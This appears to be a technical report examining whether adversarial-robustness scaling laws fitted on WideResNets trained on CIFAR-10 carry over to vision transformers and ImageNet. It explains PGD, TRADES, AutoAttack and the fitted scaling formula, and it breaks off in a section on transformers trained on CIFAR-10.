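# Whether adversarial robustness scaling laws from WideResNets on CIFAR-10 hold for vision transformers and ImageNet

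## The question and the terms it needs

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when an attacker alters its input within a fixed limit. An adversarial example is an input altered within that limit so that the classifier mislabels it. Neural networks that classify images are highly vulnerable to adversarial examples, including ones that look unchanged to a person. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network afresh at every training step and trains it on the altered images.

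The defence works only in part. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the best networks label it almost perfectly under ordinary conditions. Accuracy on the same images under attack was 71% when Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, whether a lack of scale explained the gap. They trained WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks, in eight sizes on up to 100 million computer-generated images. They used the results to fit a formula that predicts the loss under attack from the size of the network and the number and quality of the training images.

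Such a formula is a scaling law, and this one rests on a single family of networks and a single dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledged this. They had found that network and dataset should grow at roughly the same rate when image quality is high, and they suggested examining this more generally, for example with vision transformers on ImageNet. Vision transformers differ in design from WideResNets, and ImageNet has more and larger photographs than CIFAR-10, in 1,000 classes. The untested case therefore changes both the network and the dataset, which is the main reason the question is hard to answer.

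### Attacks and budgets

In this report, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, $f_\theta$ is a network with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss, which rises as the network gives the correct label less probability. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, subject to $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest absolute entry, so no pixel value can change by more than $\varepsilon$, which is called the perturbation budget.

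A digital photograph stores each pixel as three values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255, so budgets are written as fractions of 255. If a pixel has values (120, 64, 200) and the budget is 8/255, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208. Changing the pixel to (128, 56, 208) is therefore allowed, but changing it to (129, 64, 200) is not, even if the rest of the image stays the same, because red has moved by 9. The cap applies to each value separately, not to their total, so the attacker may shift all 3,072 values in a 32×32 image at once.

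*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Exact methods for checking every perturbation do not scale to networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is.

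The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any value that exceeds the budget back to the budget's edge. Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 10 steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. A value that starts at its original level and always moves in the same direction reaches the edge after four steps. A fifth step would put it 10/255 from the original, so the projection returns it to a distance of 8/255. Real runs start from a random point inside the budget. The number in a label such as PGD-20 is the number of steps.

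### Training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one expression:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is over the attacker's permitted perturbations and picks the one that gives the highest loss, while the outer minimum is over the model parameters, which the developer chooses to keep that worst-case loss low. Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with PGD, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images as in ordinary training.

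PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. To see how far short it might fall, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They also found that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, so model size has been part of this subject from early on.

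Most later work on CIFAR-10, including the scaling law, uses a variant called TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. One is natural error, the mistakes on clean images. The other is boundary error, which comes from images that the network labels correctly but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted perturbation can push them across. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

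$$\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the attack changes the model's prediction, regardless of the label. A larger weight $\beta$ increases robustness but somewhat lowers clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues set $\beta = 5$, and the loss in their law combines clean and attacked performance in this way. Losses from studies that use another $\beta$, or plain PGD training, are on a different scale.

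### Measuring what survives

PGD takes so little compute that it can be run constantly, but it can overestimate robustness. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, using identical settings but different random seeds. One run scored 24.4% under PGD-10 and 20.3% under a stronger test. Another scored higher under PGD-10, at 28.7%, but only 10.4% under the stronger test. In the second run, the loss surface had become so jagged that its gradients no longer led PGD to the damaging perturbations, a failure known as gradient masking. This happened in seven runs in ten with $\beta = 3$ and batches of 256 images, and in none with $\beta = 6$.

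AutoAttack, the stronger test, was introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). It combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes and different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it catches many cases of gradient masking. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), AutoAttack was first tested on 49 published defences and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. For eight of the 49, the drop exceeded 30 percentage points.

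AutoAttack can still overestimate robust accuracy. For one defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack gave 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues lowered that to 7.4% by restarting Square Attack 30 times. The gap is usually small for adversarially trained networks without that kind of defence. Bartoldson and colleagues drew their scaling curves with a 40-step PGD attack, which they say tends to give robust accuracy about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does, and reported AutoAttack results for their final models.

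RobustBench is a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack. It fixes the perturbation budget for each dataset and excludes designs that merely obstruct the attacks, such as networks with random components. Most work on robustness scaling uses the same settings.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Usual image size | 32×32 | 224×224 |
| Values the attacker may alter | 3,072 | 150,528 |
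| Real training images | 50,000 | 1.28 million |
| Budget ε (ℓ∞) | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Test images on RobustBench | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The image size for ImageNet is only "usual" because the leaderboard accepts networks that work at any resolution. It applies the same limit of 4/255 to all of them, although a larger image gives the attacker more values to alter. Robust training also developed mainly on CIFAR-10 and with networks from the ResNet family. When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench, it listed 63 entries for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet, and every network in its shared collection was a ResNet or a WideResNet.

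### Filters and patches

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter covers a few neighbouring pixels at a time and applies the same weights everywhere, so a filter that responds to an edge in one corner responds to the same edge in any other. Each successive layer draws on a larger area of the image. A residual network adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, which makes deep networks trainable.

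Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, gave each layer more filters instead of adding more layers, and their 16-layer network outperformed thin networks with a thousand layers. In the name WRN-82-16, 82 is the depth and 16 is the width multiplier. Widening a network increases its number of parameters, $N$, more than deepening it by the same factor. Among the networks used to derive the scaling law, going from WRN-28-4 to WRN-28-12 triples the width and raises $N$ about ninefold, from 6 million to 53 million. Going from WRN-28-12 to WRN-82-12 roughly triples the depth and raises $N$ about 3.4-fold, to 178 million.

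A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and adds a marker of its position. Layers of self-attention then update each token with information from all the others, using weights that depend on the tokens' contents. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ cut into patches of side $p$ gives $HW/p^2$ tokens. For example, ViT-B/16, the "base" size with 16-pixel patches, makes 196 tokens from a 224×224 image.

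*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran et al., 2024) lists three assumptions about images that a convolutional network builds in: neighbouring pixels are related, a pattern means the same wherever it appears, and small features combine into larger ones stage by stage. A ViT drops the staged hierarchy and keeps weaker versions of the other two, but it can also work without the neighbourhood assumption. A small transformer that treated every pixel as its own token reached 86.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 83.7% with 2×2 patches.

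The assumptions built into convolutional networks let them learn from less data. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the ViT, got its strong results by pre-training on large amounts of data. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) found that after training on 300 million images, the early layers of large ViTs attended partly to nearby patches and partly to the whole image. After training on ImageNet alone, those layers had not learned to attend locally, and the models performed much worse. A convolutional network doesn't have to learn this, because its design makes its early layers local from the start. This is a reason to suspect that the part of a scaling law that deals with data might change with the architecture, though these experiments used no adversarial training.

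The standard ViTs range from 5.6 million parameters (Tiny) to 303.5 million (Large), almost the same range as the WideResNets behind the law, which run from 6 million to 316 million. But models with equal $N$ can require different amounts of computation. A 32×32 image cut into 16-pixel patches gives only four tokens, so researchers use smaller patches for CIFAR-10. *S2O* (2026), a study of adversarial training methods, cut them from 16×16 to 4×4, which gives 64 tokens. This changes the parameter count of a ViT-B by less than one per cent but multiplies the computation per image by at least sixteen.

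### Scaling laws, and four ways for one to carry over

A scaling law describes how error or loss falls as a model, its training data or its compute grows. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured such curves in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each, error fell as a power of the number of training examples, with exponents of 0.07 to 0.35 in magnitude. Halving the error that more data can remove takes about seven times as much data at an exponent of 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07.

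The form most later work uses comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $D$ is the amount of training data, counted in images for a classifier, and $\beta$ is an exponent unrelated to the weight in TRADES. The $N$ term shrinks as the network grows, and the $D$ term shrinks as the data grows. $E$ is the irreducible error, which remains however large the network and dataset become. The law for WideResNets takes this form and adds the effect of image quality.

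The formula also says how to spend a budget. If training compute $C$ is proportional to $N$ times $D$, the choice of the two that gives the lowest loss, called compute-optimal, grows as

$$N^* \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Equal exponents mean that the numbers of parameters and images should both grow as the square root of compute. The constants $A$ and $B$ do not affect these rates, but they determine how large the network should be at a given budget, and therefore the ratio of images to parameters.

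Asking whether a scaling law "holds" in a new setting can involve up to four questions. The easiest is whether larger networks, more data and better images still raise robustness, which a few well-matched training runs can show. The second is whether the loss still follows a sum of power laws above a floor. Testing this takes a grid of network and dataset sizes, because many curves look like a power law over a short range. If the form holds, the third question is whether the exponents keep their values, since the rule for dividing compute between $N$ and $D$ depends on them. The most demanding question is whether the constants, including the limit $E$, also stay the same, since predicting a particular network's score before training it requires them.

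The constants are very unlikely to be the same for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because a classifier that assigns equal probability to every class has a cross-entropy of 2.3 with ten classes and 6.9 with a thousand. It still makes sense to ask whether ImageNet has the same kind of limit, and whether it has the same cause.

Studies of ordinary training suggest that scaling exponents can survive a change of architecture, at least within limits, but they disagree about a change of data. Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures shifted the curve down without changing its steepness, while steepness differed between kinds of task. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) ties the exponents to broad properties of the data, such as its intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which it varies. It also found that merging several classes into one left the data exponent unchanged, which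 suggests that the step from 10 classes to 1,000 should matter less than the change in the photographs themselves. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of today's language models, and that data and architecture alter only the coefficients. Their evidence comes from transformers predicting text, a very different setting from PGD on photographs. None of the three studies tested adversarial training.

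### Changing one thing at a time

Two architectures and two datasets make four combinations.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| **Convolutional network** | the fitted law | only the dataset differs |
| **Vision transformer** | only the architecture differs | the case in question |

Comparing only WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with ViTs on ImageNet shows whether the law holds, but not why it fails if it does. Suppose the data exponent were 0.3 for the first combination and 0.2 for the second (invented numbers). If ViTs on CIFAR-10 also gave 0.2 while convolutional networks on ImageNet gave 0.3, the architecture would be the likely cause. If ViTs on CIFAR-10 gave 0.3 and convolutional networks on ImageNet gave 0.2, the likely cause would be the dataset. If both gave 0.3, the exponent would change only when a transformer is trained on ImageNet. Such an interaction is quite possible because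 ViTs depend on large datasets, and detecting it requires results from all four combinations.

Real experiments don't separate the dataset from the architecture as neatly as this table does. Moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet usually also halves the budget, and it changes a transformer's patch size, which slightly changes the network. Moving from a WideResNet to a ViT on CIFAR-10 often adds training data. The transformers in *S2O* were trained on ImageNet before their adversarial training on CIFAR-10, whereas the WideResNets behind the scaling law were trained only on CIFAR-10-style images. If we left the earlier ImageNet training out of $D$, we would attribute to the architecture any robustness that came from those images.

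## The scaling law measured on WideResNets and CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues trained 233 combinations of network, image source and dataset size to study how robustness scales. Their eight networks ranged from WRN-28-4, with 6 million parameters, to WRN-82-16, with 316 million. All the training images came from generative models, which learn from real photographs to produce similar ones.

### The training runs

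Five of the seven image sources were the same generator, EDM, run for different numbers of steps. EDM is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it, and fewer steps give cruder images. The other two sources, PFGM++ and DG, are related generators whose images were slightly better. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better, and a perfect match scores zero.

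| Image source | FID | Dataset sizes (millions of images) |
|---|---|---|
| EDM, 5 steps | 35.54 | 5, 10, 30 |
| EDM, 6 steps | 14.26 | 5, 10, 30 |
| EDM, 7 steps | 6.79 | 5, 10, 30, 70, 100 |
| EDM, 10 steps | 2.48 | 5, 10, 30 |
| EDM, 20 steps | 1.82 | 5, 10, 30, 70, 100 |
| PFGM++ | 1.76 | 5, 10, 30, 70, 100 |
| DG | 1.65 | 5, 10, 30, 70, 100 |

That makes 29 datasets for each of the eight networks, and one further run used 300 million images from the three best sources.

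Apart from a few repeats, a network saw each image only once, so $D$ is both the number of images seen and the number of different images. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the first number is much larger because the network goes through the same images many times. Seeing 100 million images, for example, would take 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10. The law measures how much new images help, and it may not apply to a network that sees ImageNet's photographs repeatedly.

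Every run used the same attack settings and the TRADES loss. The batch size and learning rate depended on the number of training images but not on network size. Bartoldson and colleagues then ran the 40-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10's real test images and recorded the loss and accuracy.

### Three ways to fit the results

They analysed the runs in three ways, which they number as Approaches 1 to 3.

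In Approach 1, Bartoldson and colleagues plotted the loss of every run on one image source against the training compute used so far, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). At each level of compute, they found the lowest loss that any run had reached and noted the $N$ and $D$ that produced it. These lowest losses form a curve called the envelope. They then fitted power laws to show how the best loss, $N$ and $D$ change with compute. This method needs no assumption about how $N$ and $D$ combine, but it treats each image source separately, and its power law for the loss has no floor.

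Approach 2 fits the sum of two power laws and a floor, with extra terms for image quality. Approach 3 changes the data term so that low-quality images stop helping after a certain point.

The numbering can confuse readers who know the language-model literature, because this Approach 2 uses the formula that *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* calls Approach 3. Approach 2 in that paper instead fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that the parabola method misestimates the best split between parameters and data even when the losses contain no noise. On data from Llama 3, it overestimated the best amount of training text by about 60% compared with a direct fit of the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula directly, so their result doesn't have this problem.

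### The formula and its parameters

Approach 2 predicts the loss as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

where the floor and the data coefficient depend on image quality:

$$E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}, \qquad B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a fitted exponent, not the perturbation budget. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the five basic parameters to the runs on DG images. They then held those values fixed and fitted $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$ to runs on EDM images made with 7, 10 and 20 steps.

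| $A$ | $B$ | $E$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\epsilon$ | $\zeta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.69 | 9.89 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small and almost equal. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the first term by about 15%, and doubling the number of images does the same to the second. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

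The positive $\epsilon$ means that worse images raise the floor. They also shrink the data term, because $\zeta$ is negative. The curve therefore starts closer to a higher floor, and additional images reduce the loss by less. Going from DG images to 7-step EDM images, the floor rises from 0.56 to 0.67 and $B'$ falls from 7.5 to 5.6.

A second fit turns loss into accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

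Bartoldson and colleagues fitted this line to networks trained on DG images, each taken at its lowest loss, and the fit is close ($R^2 = 0.98$). Along the line, lowering the loss by 0.01 raises accuracy by about 0.75 percentage points. A different training loss or a dataset with 1,000 classes would need a different line. With perfect images and unlimited $N$ and $D$, the loss would be 0.48 and the accuracy about 90%. They compared this limit with human performance.

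### Dividing compute between network and data

For these runs, training compute was

$$C \approx 7822\,ND$$

with an error of at most 1%. The usual factor for language models is 6. The factor here is much larger because every training step includes the attack, and because a convolutional filter applies each weight at many positions in the image. A ViT would have its own factor, which would depend on how many patches it makes from an image.

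Let $K = C/7822$, so that $D = K/N$. Substituting this into the formula leaves the loss as a function of $N$ alone:

$$L(N) = A N^{-\alpha} + B' K^{-\beta} N^{\beta} + E'$$

A larger network shrinks the first term, but it also leaves compute for fewer images, which raises the second. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero, which gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}}$$

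At this point, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more images. Solving for $N$ and $D$:

$$N^* = G K^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D^* = G^{-1} K^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B'}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Bartoldson and colleagues report exponents of 0.48 for $N$ and 0.52 for $D$. The rounded values in the table above give 0.49 and 0.51. Both pairs are close to an even split.

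### A worked example, and the networks that tested it

Before this study, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters held the record for this type of network. Training a network of that size on 100 million DG images takes 7822 × 267 million × 100 million, or about $2.1 \times 10^{20}$, FLOPs, and $K$ is $2.67 \times 10^{16}$. With an FID of 1.65, $G$ is 0.85, and the formula gives the best split of the same compute as about 93 million parameters and 287 million images.

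| | 267M parameters, 100M images | 93M parameters, 287M images |
|---|---|---|
| Network term, $A/N^{\alpha}$ | 0.0635 | 0.0818 |
| Data term, $B'/D^{\beta}$ | 0.1088 | 0.0854 |
| Floor, $E'$ | 0.5610 | 0.5610 |
| Predicted loss | 0.733 | 0.728 |
| Predicted accuracy under PGD | 70.8% | 71.2% |

Making the network almost three times too large therefore lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points. The floor, which no split of the compute can change, makes up more than three quarters of the loss in both columns. The best split should reach the larger network's loss with about 23% less compute. Bartoldson and colleagues report matching the earlier record with 20% less.

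The curve is just as flat below the best size. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the size of the network and training it for longer, to the same loss, takes about 10% more compute (the rounded parameters give closer to 14%). The extra training is worthwhile for anyone who will use the network heavily, since a smaller network takes less compute to run. Because the curve is so flat, researchers who want to locate the best size experimentally have to detect very small differences in loss.

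They then trained several networks at sizes chosen using the fits. WRN-82-8, with 79 million parameters, used the same compute as the model that set the earlier record, and WRN-94-16 used far more. The next table compares the results with the formula's predictions.

| Network | Parameters | Images seen | Predicted accuracy (PGD) | Measured accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, earlier record | 267M | about 100M | 70.8% | 70.69% |
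| WRN-82-8 | 79M | about 340M | 71.2% | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 | 366M | 500M | 73.6% | 73.71% |

The agreement is partly a coincidence. After allowing for the usual one-point gap between PGD and AutoAttack, all three networks did about a point better than the law predicts. One likely reason is that their training data included one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones, while the runs used to fit the law had no real images. Real images weren't essential for a good result, since another network, trained only on 300 million synthetic images, reached 71.7%.

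The law did better at predicting differences. It predicts that WRN-94-16 beats the earlier record by 2.9 points, and the measured gap was 3.0. This is the most convincing evidence for the law, because WRN-94-16 was larger than any network in the fit and was trained on five times as many images as the largest dataset in the fit. The smaller gap between WRN-70-16 and WRN-82-8 is weaker evidence. The law predicts 0.4 points and the measured gap was 0.9, but each score comes from a single network, and the sampling error from using 10,000 test images is alone about 0.45 points per score.

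### Why the envelope gives different exponents

On PFGM++ images, Approach 1 gives exponents of 0.56 for $N$ and 0.43 for $D$, which favours larger networks more than Approach 2 does. On the 5-step EDM images, the worst of the seven sources, Approach 1 gives 0.73 and 0.27.

A limit on the number of images probably explains part of the first difference. No run in the envelope used more than 100 million images. By the formula, the best dataset passes that size at about $2.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, roughly a tenth of the largest budget in the study. Beyond that point, no run has the best combination of network and data. At $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, for instance, the formula recommends 93 million parameters, but a network of that size would reach the image limit at about a third of this compute. Only the two largest networks had runs that used this much compute. The upper end of the envelope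 therefore consists of networks that are larger than optimal, which raises the exponent for $N$.

The much steeper exponent on poor images has another cause. Bartoldson and colleagues explain it by saying that poor images are less useful, and Approach 3 shows how this works:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q \cdot \mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta} + E'$$

Inside the brackets, $B/D$ shrinks as images are added, but the part that contains FID stays the same. Once $B/D$ is much smaller than the FID part, more images hardly change the sum. With the fitted values ($B = 7000$, $Q = 0.007$, $\kappa = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.22$), going from 5 to 30 million DG images lowers the bracketed term from 0.236 to 0.160. The same increase in 5-step EDM images lowers it only from 0.440 to 0.435. When extra images have so little effect, almost all additional compute should go into the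 network.

The 5-step EDM runs stopped at 30 million images, so the limit on dataset size may have steepened their exponent too. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because Bartoldson and colleagues saw the exponents move towards 0.5 between 5-step and 6-step EDM, and both sources had the same limit.

Approach 2 cannot reproduce this change because FID affects only the constant $G$ in its formula, not the exponents. It also fits poorly when the 5-step images are included. Approach 3 fits all seven sources. For any FID above zero, its recommended split is nearly even at first and shifts towards larger networks as compute grows. For an FID of zero, it gives constant exponents of 0.47 and 0.53, almost the same as Approach 2's.

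The choice of approach matters more the further one extrapolates. The next table gives the predictions for PFGM++ images at $10^{25}$ FLOPs, about 40,000 times the largest budget used for the envelope.

| | Exponent for $N$ | Exponent for $D$ | Floor | Loss at $10^{25}$ FLOPs | As robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 1 | 0.56 | 0.43 | none | 0.50 | 88% |
| Approach 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 80% |
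| Approach 3 | changes with compute | changes with compute | 0.55 | 0.63 | 79% |

Approach 1 predicts a loss below the lowest loss possible under the other two. Bartoldson and colleagues regard the three sets of results as similar, which is fair for the practical advice, since all three imply that the earlier record network was too large for its training data. But a gap of eight or nine points in the predicted loss at very large budgets is hard to call agreement.

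### How well the fit stands up

Bartoldson and colleagues excluded runs from the fits for Approaches 2 and 3 if they had fewer than 100 million parameters, more than 10 million images and an FID below 10. This removed 12 of the 40 runs on DG images. Their reason was that small networks underfit large, high-quality datasets. WRN-28-4, for example, had a higher loss on the larger datasets than Approach 3 predicts.

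Restoring these runs changes the Approach 2 parameters very little: $A$ becomes 7.6, $B$ 9.70, $E$ 0.49, $\alpha$ 0.25, $\epsilon$ 0.14 and $\zeta$ −0.25, while $\beta$ stays at 0.23. In the worked example, the best split moves to about 88 million parameters and 302 million images. This is reassuring about the parameters, but it doesn't show that the formula describes the restored runs. The fit uses the Huber loss, an error measure that limits the influence of points far from the curve, so a dozen badly predicted runs need not change the parameters much. The formula also assumes that extra images lower the loss by the same amount for networks of any size, but the underfitting of small networks suggests that this is only approximately true.

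The tests on new image sources were more demanding. Bartoldson and colleagues left PFGM++ and 6-step EDM out of the Approach 2 fit and found that it predicted their losses accurately. PFGM++ was an easy case because its FID lies between those of DG and 20-step EDM. The 6-step EDM images have an FID of 14.26, about twice that of the worst source in the fit, so the accurate prediction for them is stronger evidence for the fit.

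Rounding limits the precision of the parameters. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-examined the language-model fit from which this procedure comes. They found that the optimiser had stopped too early, and that rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size. The WideResNet values are also given to two decimals, and in the worst case rounding alone could move the accuracy in the worked example by almost two percentage points. Comparisons between two predictions are less affected, because both contain the same errors.

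When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to 240 language-model runs, each exponent had a standard error of about 0.02. The basic WideResNet parameters come from 28 runs. If the WideResNet exponents are at least as uncertain, 0.48 and 0.52 can't be distinguished from an even split.

Extrapolation is also uncertain because different parameter values can fit the same runs equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of language-model runs and looked for alternative parameters that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute, the compute needed for a given loss differed between equally good fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set of runs. Their standard fits started the search from 3,125 combinations of parameter values, the same number that Bartoldson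 and colleagues used. Nobody has run this analysis on the WideResNet data, but the same problem probably applies there. Predictions inside the range of the runs, or a few times beyond it, are fairly safe. The floor is much less certain, because no run came close to it.

The exponents may also depend on how carefully each network was tuned. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) investigated why two well-known studies had found different exponents, 0.88 and 0.5, for the best model size. They reproduced the higher value, then lowered it to about 0.5 by counting the compute of the last layer, shortening the warm-up at the start of training, and tuning the optimiser for each model size. The tuning step lowered the exponent from 0.60 to between 0.50 and 0.52. Bartoldson and colleagues tuned only for dataset size, so their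 exponent for $N$ might shift if each WideResNet had its own settings. A ViT study with different tuning could also find another exponent for reasons unrelated to the architecture.

The constants depend on the training recipe too. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, 2023) trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10 at about the same time and related AutoAttack accuracy to compute alone. One of their runs followed a published recipe for a WRN-70-16 trained with a million synthetic images. The original had scored 63.58%, but theirs reached 59.92%, and careful checking did not explain the difference. This 3.7-point gap between two supposedly identical networks is larger than the 3.0 points by which WRN-94-16 beat the earlier record. A comparison between a WideResNet from one group and a ViT from another could easily be off by as much.

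The most important limitation in applying the law to transformers is that all eight networks came from one family. They had only three widths and five depths, so $\alpha$ describes what happens as WideResNets grow in one particular way. Even a modest redesign can change the results. Another group raised the earlier record network's score from 70.69% to 71.07% by altering its design.

### The relations inside the law

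The formula combines several relations, and some of them could hold for a vision transformer on ImageNet while others fail.

| Relation | Value for WideResNets on CIFAR-10 | What a test elsewhere must vary |
|---|---|---|
| Larger networks lower the loss by a power law | Exponent 0.24 | Network size, with the same data |
| More images lower the loss by a power law | Exponent 0.23, for new images | Number of images, with the same network |
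| The best network and dataset grow at about the same rate | Exponents 0.48 and 0.52, with about three images per parameter in the worked example | Both sizes, at several compute budgets |
| More compute lowers the loss above the floor slowly | Exponent 0.12 at the best split | Compute, with the split close to its best |
| Better images lower the floor | 0.67 at FID 6.79 and 0.56 at FID 1.65 | Image quality, with the same network and number of images |
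| Some loss remains at any scale | 0.48 with perfect images | Both sizes, until the curve visibly flattens |
| Accuracy rises in a straight line as loss falls | 0.75 points for each 0.01 of loss | Many networks trained with one loss function |

The even split between network and data can be tested without fitting the whole formula, by training networks of several sizes at each of a few compute budgets and seeing which size does best at each budget. The floor is the hardest to test because it requires runs so large that further growth stops helping.

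## Vision transformers on CIFAR-10

Swapping the WideResNet for a transformer on CIFAR-10 comes close to isolating the effect of the architecture. For several years, transformers at best matched WideResNets under attack, and many researchers came to regard them as unsuited to small datasets. Results published in 2025 overturned that view, though by a smaller margin than the headline figure suggests.

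### The case against transformers

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports a preliminary experiment with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 without additional data. ViT-B/16 was more robust than the small ResNet-18 but only about as robust as WRN-34-10. The paper suggests that the ViT may have needed more data or longer training.

In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried adversarial training from both random and pre-trained weights. A ViT-B that started from random weights failed to fit the training images, and its robust accuracy on them stayed at about 30%. Starting from weights learned in ordinary training on ImageNet raised the final robust accuracy by about 16 percentage points. Robust accuracy did not improve further with a pre-training set more than ten times larger, or with 80 epochs of adversarial training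 instead of 40 (an epoch is 50,000 images).

Mo and colleagues also compared Swin transformers, which limit attention to small windows of the image, with convolutional networks of similar size. On CIFAR-10, the transformers reached 44.0% and 44.9%, while the convolutional networks reached 49.0% and 51.3%. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the transformers did better, scoring 71.8% and 73.8% against 61.0% and 62.0%. The number of classes and the budget can't explain the reversal, because both tests had ten classes and a budget of 8/255. Mo and colleagues pointed to CIFAR-10's low resolution. Pre-training may also have helped the transformers on Imagenette, since its photographs come from ImageNet.

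*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) made more progress with XCiT, a transformer that computes attention between feature channels instead of between patches, and a training recipe designed for it. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list includes three sizes of XCiT, with AutoAttack scores of 32.19%, 34.21% and 35.08% from smallest to largest. The best WideResNet at the time scored 36.88%, 1.8 points above the largest XCiT.

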